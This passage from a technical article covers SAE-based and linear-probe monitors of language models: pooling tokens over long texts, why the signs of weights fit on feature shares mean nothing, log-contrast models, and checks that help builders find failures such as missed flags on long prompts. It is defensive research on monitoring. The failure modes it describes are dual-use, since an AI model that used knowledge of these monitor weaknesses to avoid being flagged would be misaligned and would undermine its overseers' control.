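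The choice of tokens also matters, as it does with attention sinks. Bajwa and Poesio removed the fixed template tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. If template tokens score the same in both classes, including them in an average that weights all tokens equally shrinks the difference between the classes to 47% of what it would be without them.

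Another way to handle length is to average before extracting features. Anthropic describes preliminary experiments with SAEs trained on the average of the model's vectors over a whole turn of conversation. This produces one set of active features per turn instead of one per token, and the features remained informative on turns 150 times longer than the training average. A language model judge preferred them to per-token features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they identified the right turn among ten only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for per-token features, which often capture specific phrases. That loss could matter less when monitoring for general attitudes than when monitoring for a single dangerous sentence.

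### Weights whose signs mean nothing

Many probes are linear, and researchers often interpret their weights. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a positive weight means that a stronger feature makes the probe more likely to flag an injection. This interpretation is possible because the features have no fixed total, so one can rise while the others stay the same.

It fails for a linear score on shares:

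score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where Σ xᵢ = 1

Adding a constant c to every weight adds c to every score, and subtracting c from the intercept b cancels the change. The table shows three versions of the same monitor, applied to token C from the first section, which has shares of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75:

| Version | Weights | Intercept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 1.5 added to each weight | 3.5, 0.5, 2 | −1.5 | 0.425 |
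| 2.5 subtracted from each weight | −0.5, −3.5, −2 | 2.5 | 0.425 |

The three versions give identical scores on every input. The second feature seems to count against a flag in the first version and in favour of one in the second, while all three features seem to count against a flag in the third. Only the differences between weights are meaningful. The first weight exceeds the second by 3 in every version, so moving 0.1 of the total from the second feature to the first raises the score by 0.3.

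Fitting software still returns a single set of weights, usually because it penalizes large ones. If the intercept isn't penalized, penalizing squared weights selects a version whose weights average zero, and penalizing absolute weights selects one whose median weight is zero. The sign of a feature's weight can therefore depend on the penalty. The on/off values of a TopK SAE have the same problem when exactly k features are active, since adding 1 to every weight adds k to every score.

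Log-contrast models solve this problem for positive shares. Quinn and colleagues credit them to a 1984 paper by Aitchison and Bacon-Shone. They use logarithms and require the weights to sum to zero:

score = β₀ + Σ βᵢ log xᵢ, where Σ βᵢ = 0

Dividing every feature by a total T subtracts log T · Σ βᵢ from the score. This term is zero because the weights sum to zero, so raw activations and shares give the same score. With weights of 1, −1 and 0, the score (apart from β₀) is the log-ratio of the first two features. The zero sum also rules out adding a constant to every weight, so the sign of each weight now has a meaning. A positive weight means that the score rises when that feature grows and the ratios among the others stay the same.

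Quinn and colleagues built log-contrasts into a neural network for medical data. They chose its settings on 13 datasets and checked them on 12 others. Their training penalizes the squared sum of the weights instead of forcing the sum to zero, so the total can still have a small effect. For example, if the weights sum to 0.01, doubling the total changes a log-contrast by 0.007.

Zeros are a greater obstacle for SAE monitors. The log of zero is undefined, so a log-contrast needs each zero replaced with a small number, and the monitor's score depends on that number. Log-contrasts therefore work better for softmax weights, or for large groups of features that are rarely zero, than for individual SAE features. For individual features, a linear probe on raw activations avoids both the need to replace zeros and the ambiguous signs, though strong correlations between features can still make the probe's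 weights unstable.

### When shares help

Shares help a monitor control for document length and overall activation magnitude. If a monitor adds up a feature's activations over a document, a document of 10,000 tokens scores about ten times as high as one of 1,000 tokens with the same mix of content. Dividing by the summed activations of all features removes this difference. Averaging over tokens also removes it, but without lowering the other features' values when one feature's activations increase.

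A stronger argument for using shares is that they remove any scale factor common to all the features on an input, so a uniform increase in activations cannot push a feature past the threshold. If a small feature is otherwise independent of the others, its share varies less than its raw activation when the common factor varies more than the total would with that factor removed.

Magnitude can also be the signal. Khatri demonstrates the software with a monitor that stops GPT-2 when the length of its vector reaches 500, which a monitor given only proportions could not do. A builder can keep the total and give it to the probe as a separate input, and training then determines whether the probe uses it.

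### Checks for builders

If a monitor uses shares, its builder can remove the dominant feature, recompute the shares and compare the monitor's verdicts before and after. Suppose the total activation is 100, with 5 from the monitored feature and 60 from the dominant feature. Removing the dominant feature raises the monitored feature's share from 5% to 12.5%. Other shares rise too, so the builder has to reset the threshold to give the same false-positive rate before comparing verdicts. If many verdicts still change, the monitor was partly measuring the dominant feature.

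A builder can also correct the SAE itself. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In affected models, two SAEs shared between 4% and 39.5% of their 50 most important features without this correction, and between 73% and 99.5% with it.

Reporting errors separately for different totals and text lengths can reveal problems that don't show up in an average. For example, an overall false-positive rate of 5% could consist of 1% on the half of inputs with large totals and 9% on the half with small ones. Bajwa and Poesio use AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores and needs no threshold. AUROC therefore can't show that a threshold has become too high for long texts, so a builder also needs the error rates at the actual threshold.

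To test the pooling, a builder can place a known harmful request in harmless texts of increasing length and record the length at which the monitor stops flagging it. The builder can then run the monitor on the same texts without the request to check whether false positives rise. Both tests are necessary because, in the Gemini results, some of the designs with the fewest misses on long prompts also had the most false positives.

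Refitting a linear monitor on shares with a different penalty shows which coefficient signs depend on the fitting method. The builder should also train a probe on raw activations with the same data. If the probe does as well as the monitor at every length and total activation, the monitor doesn't need shares.
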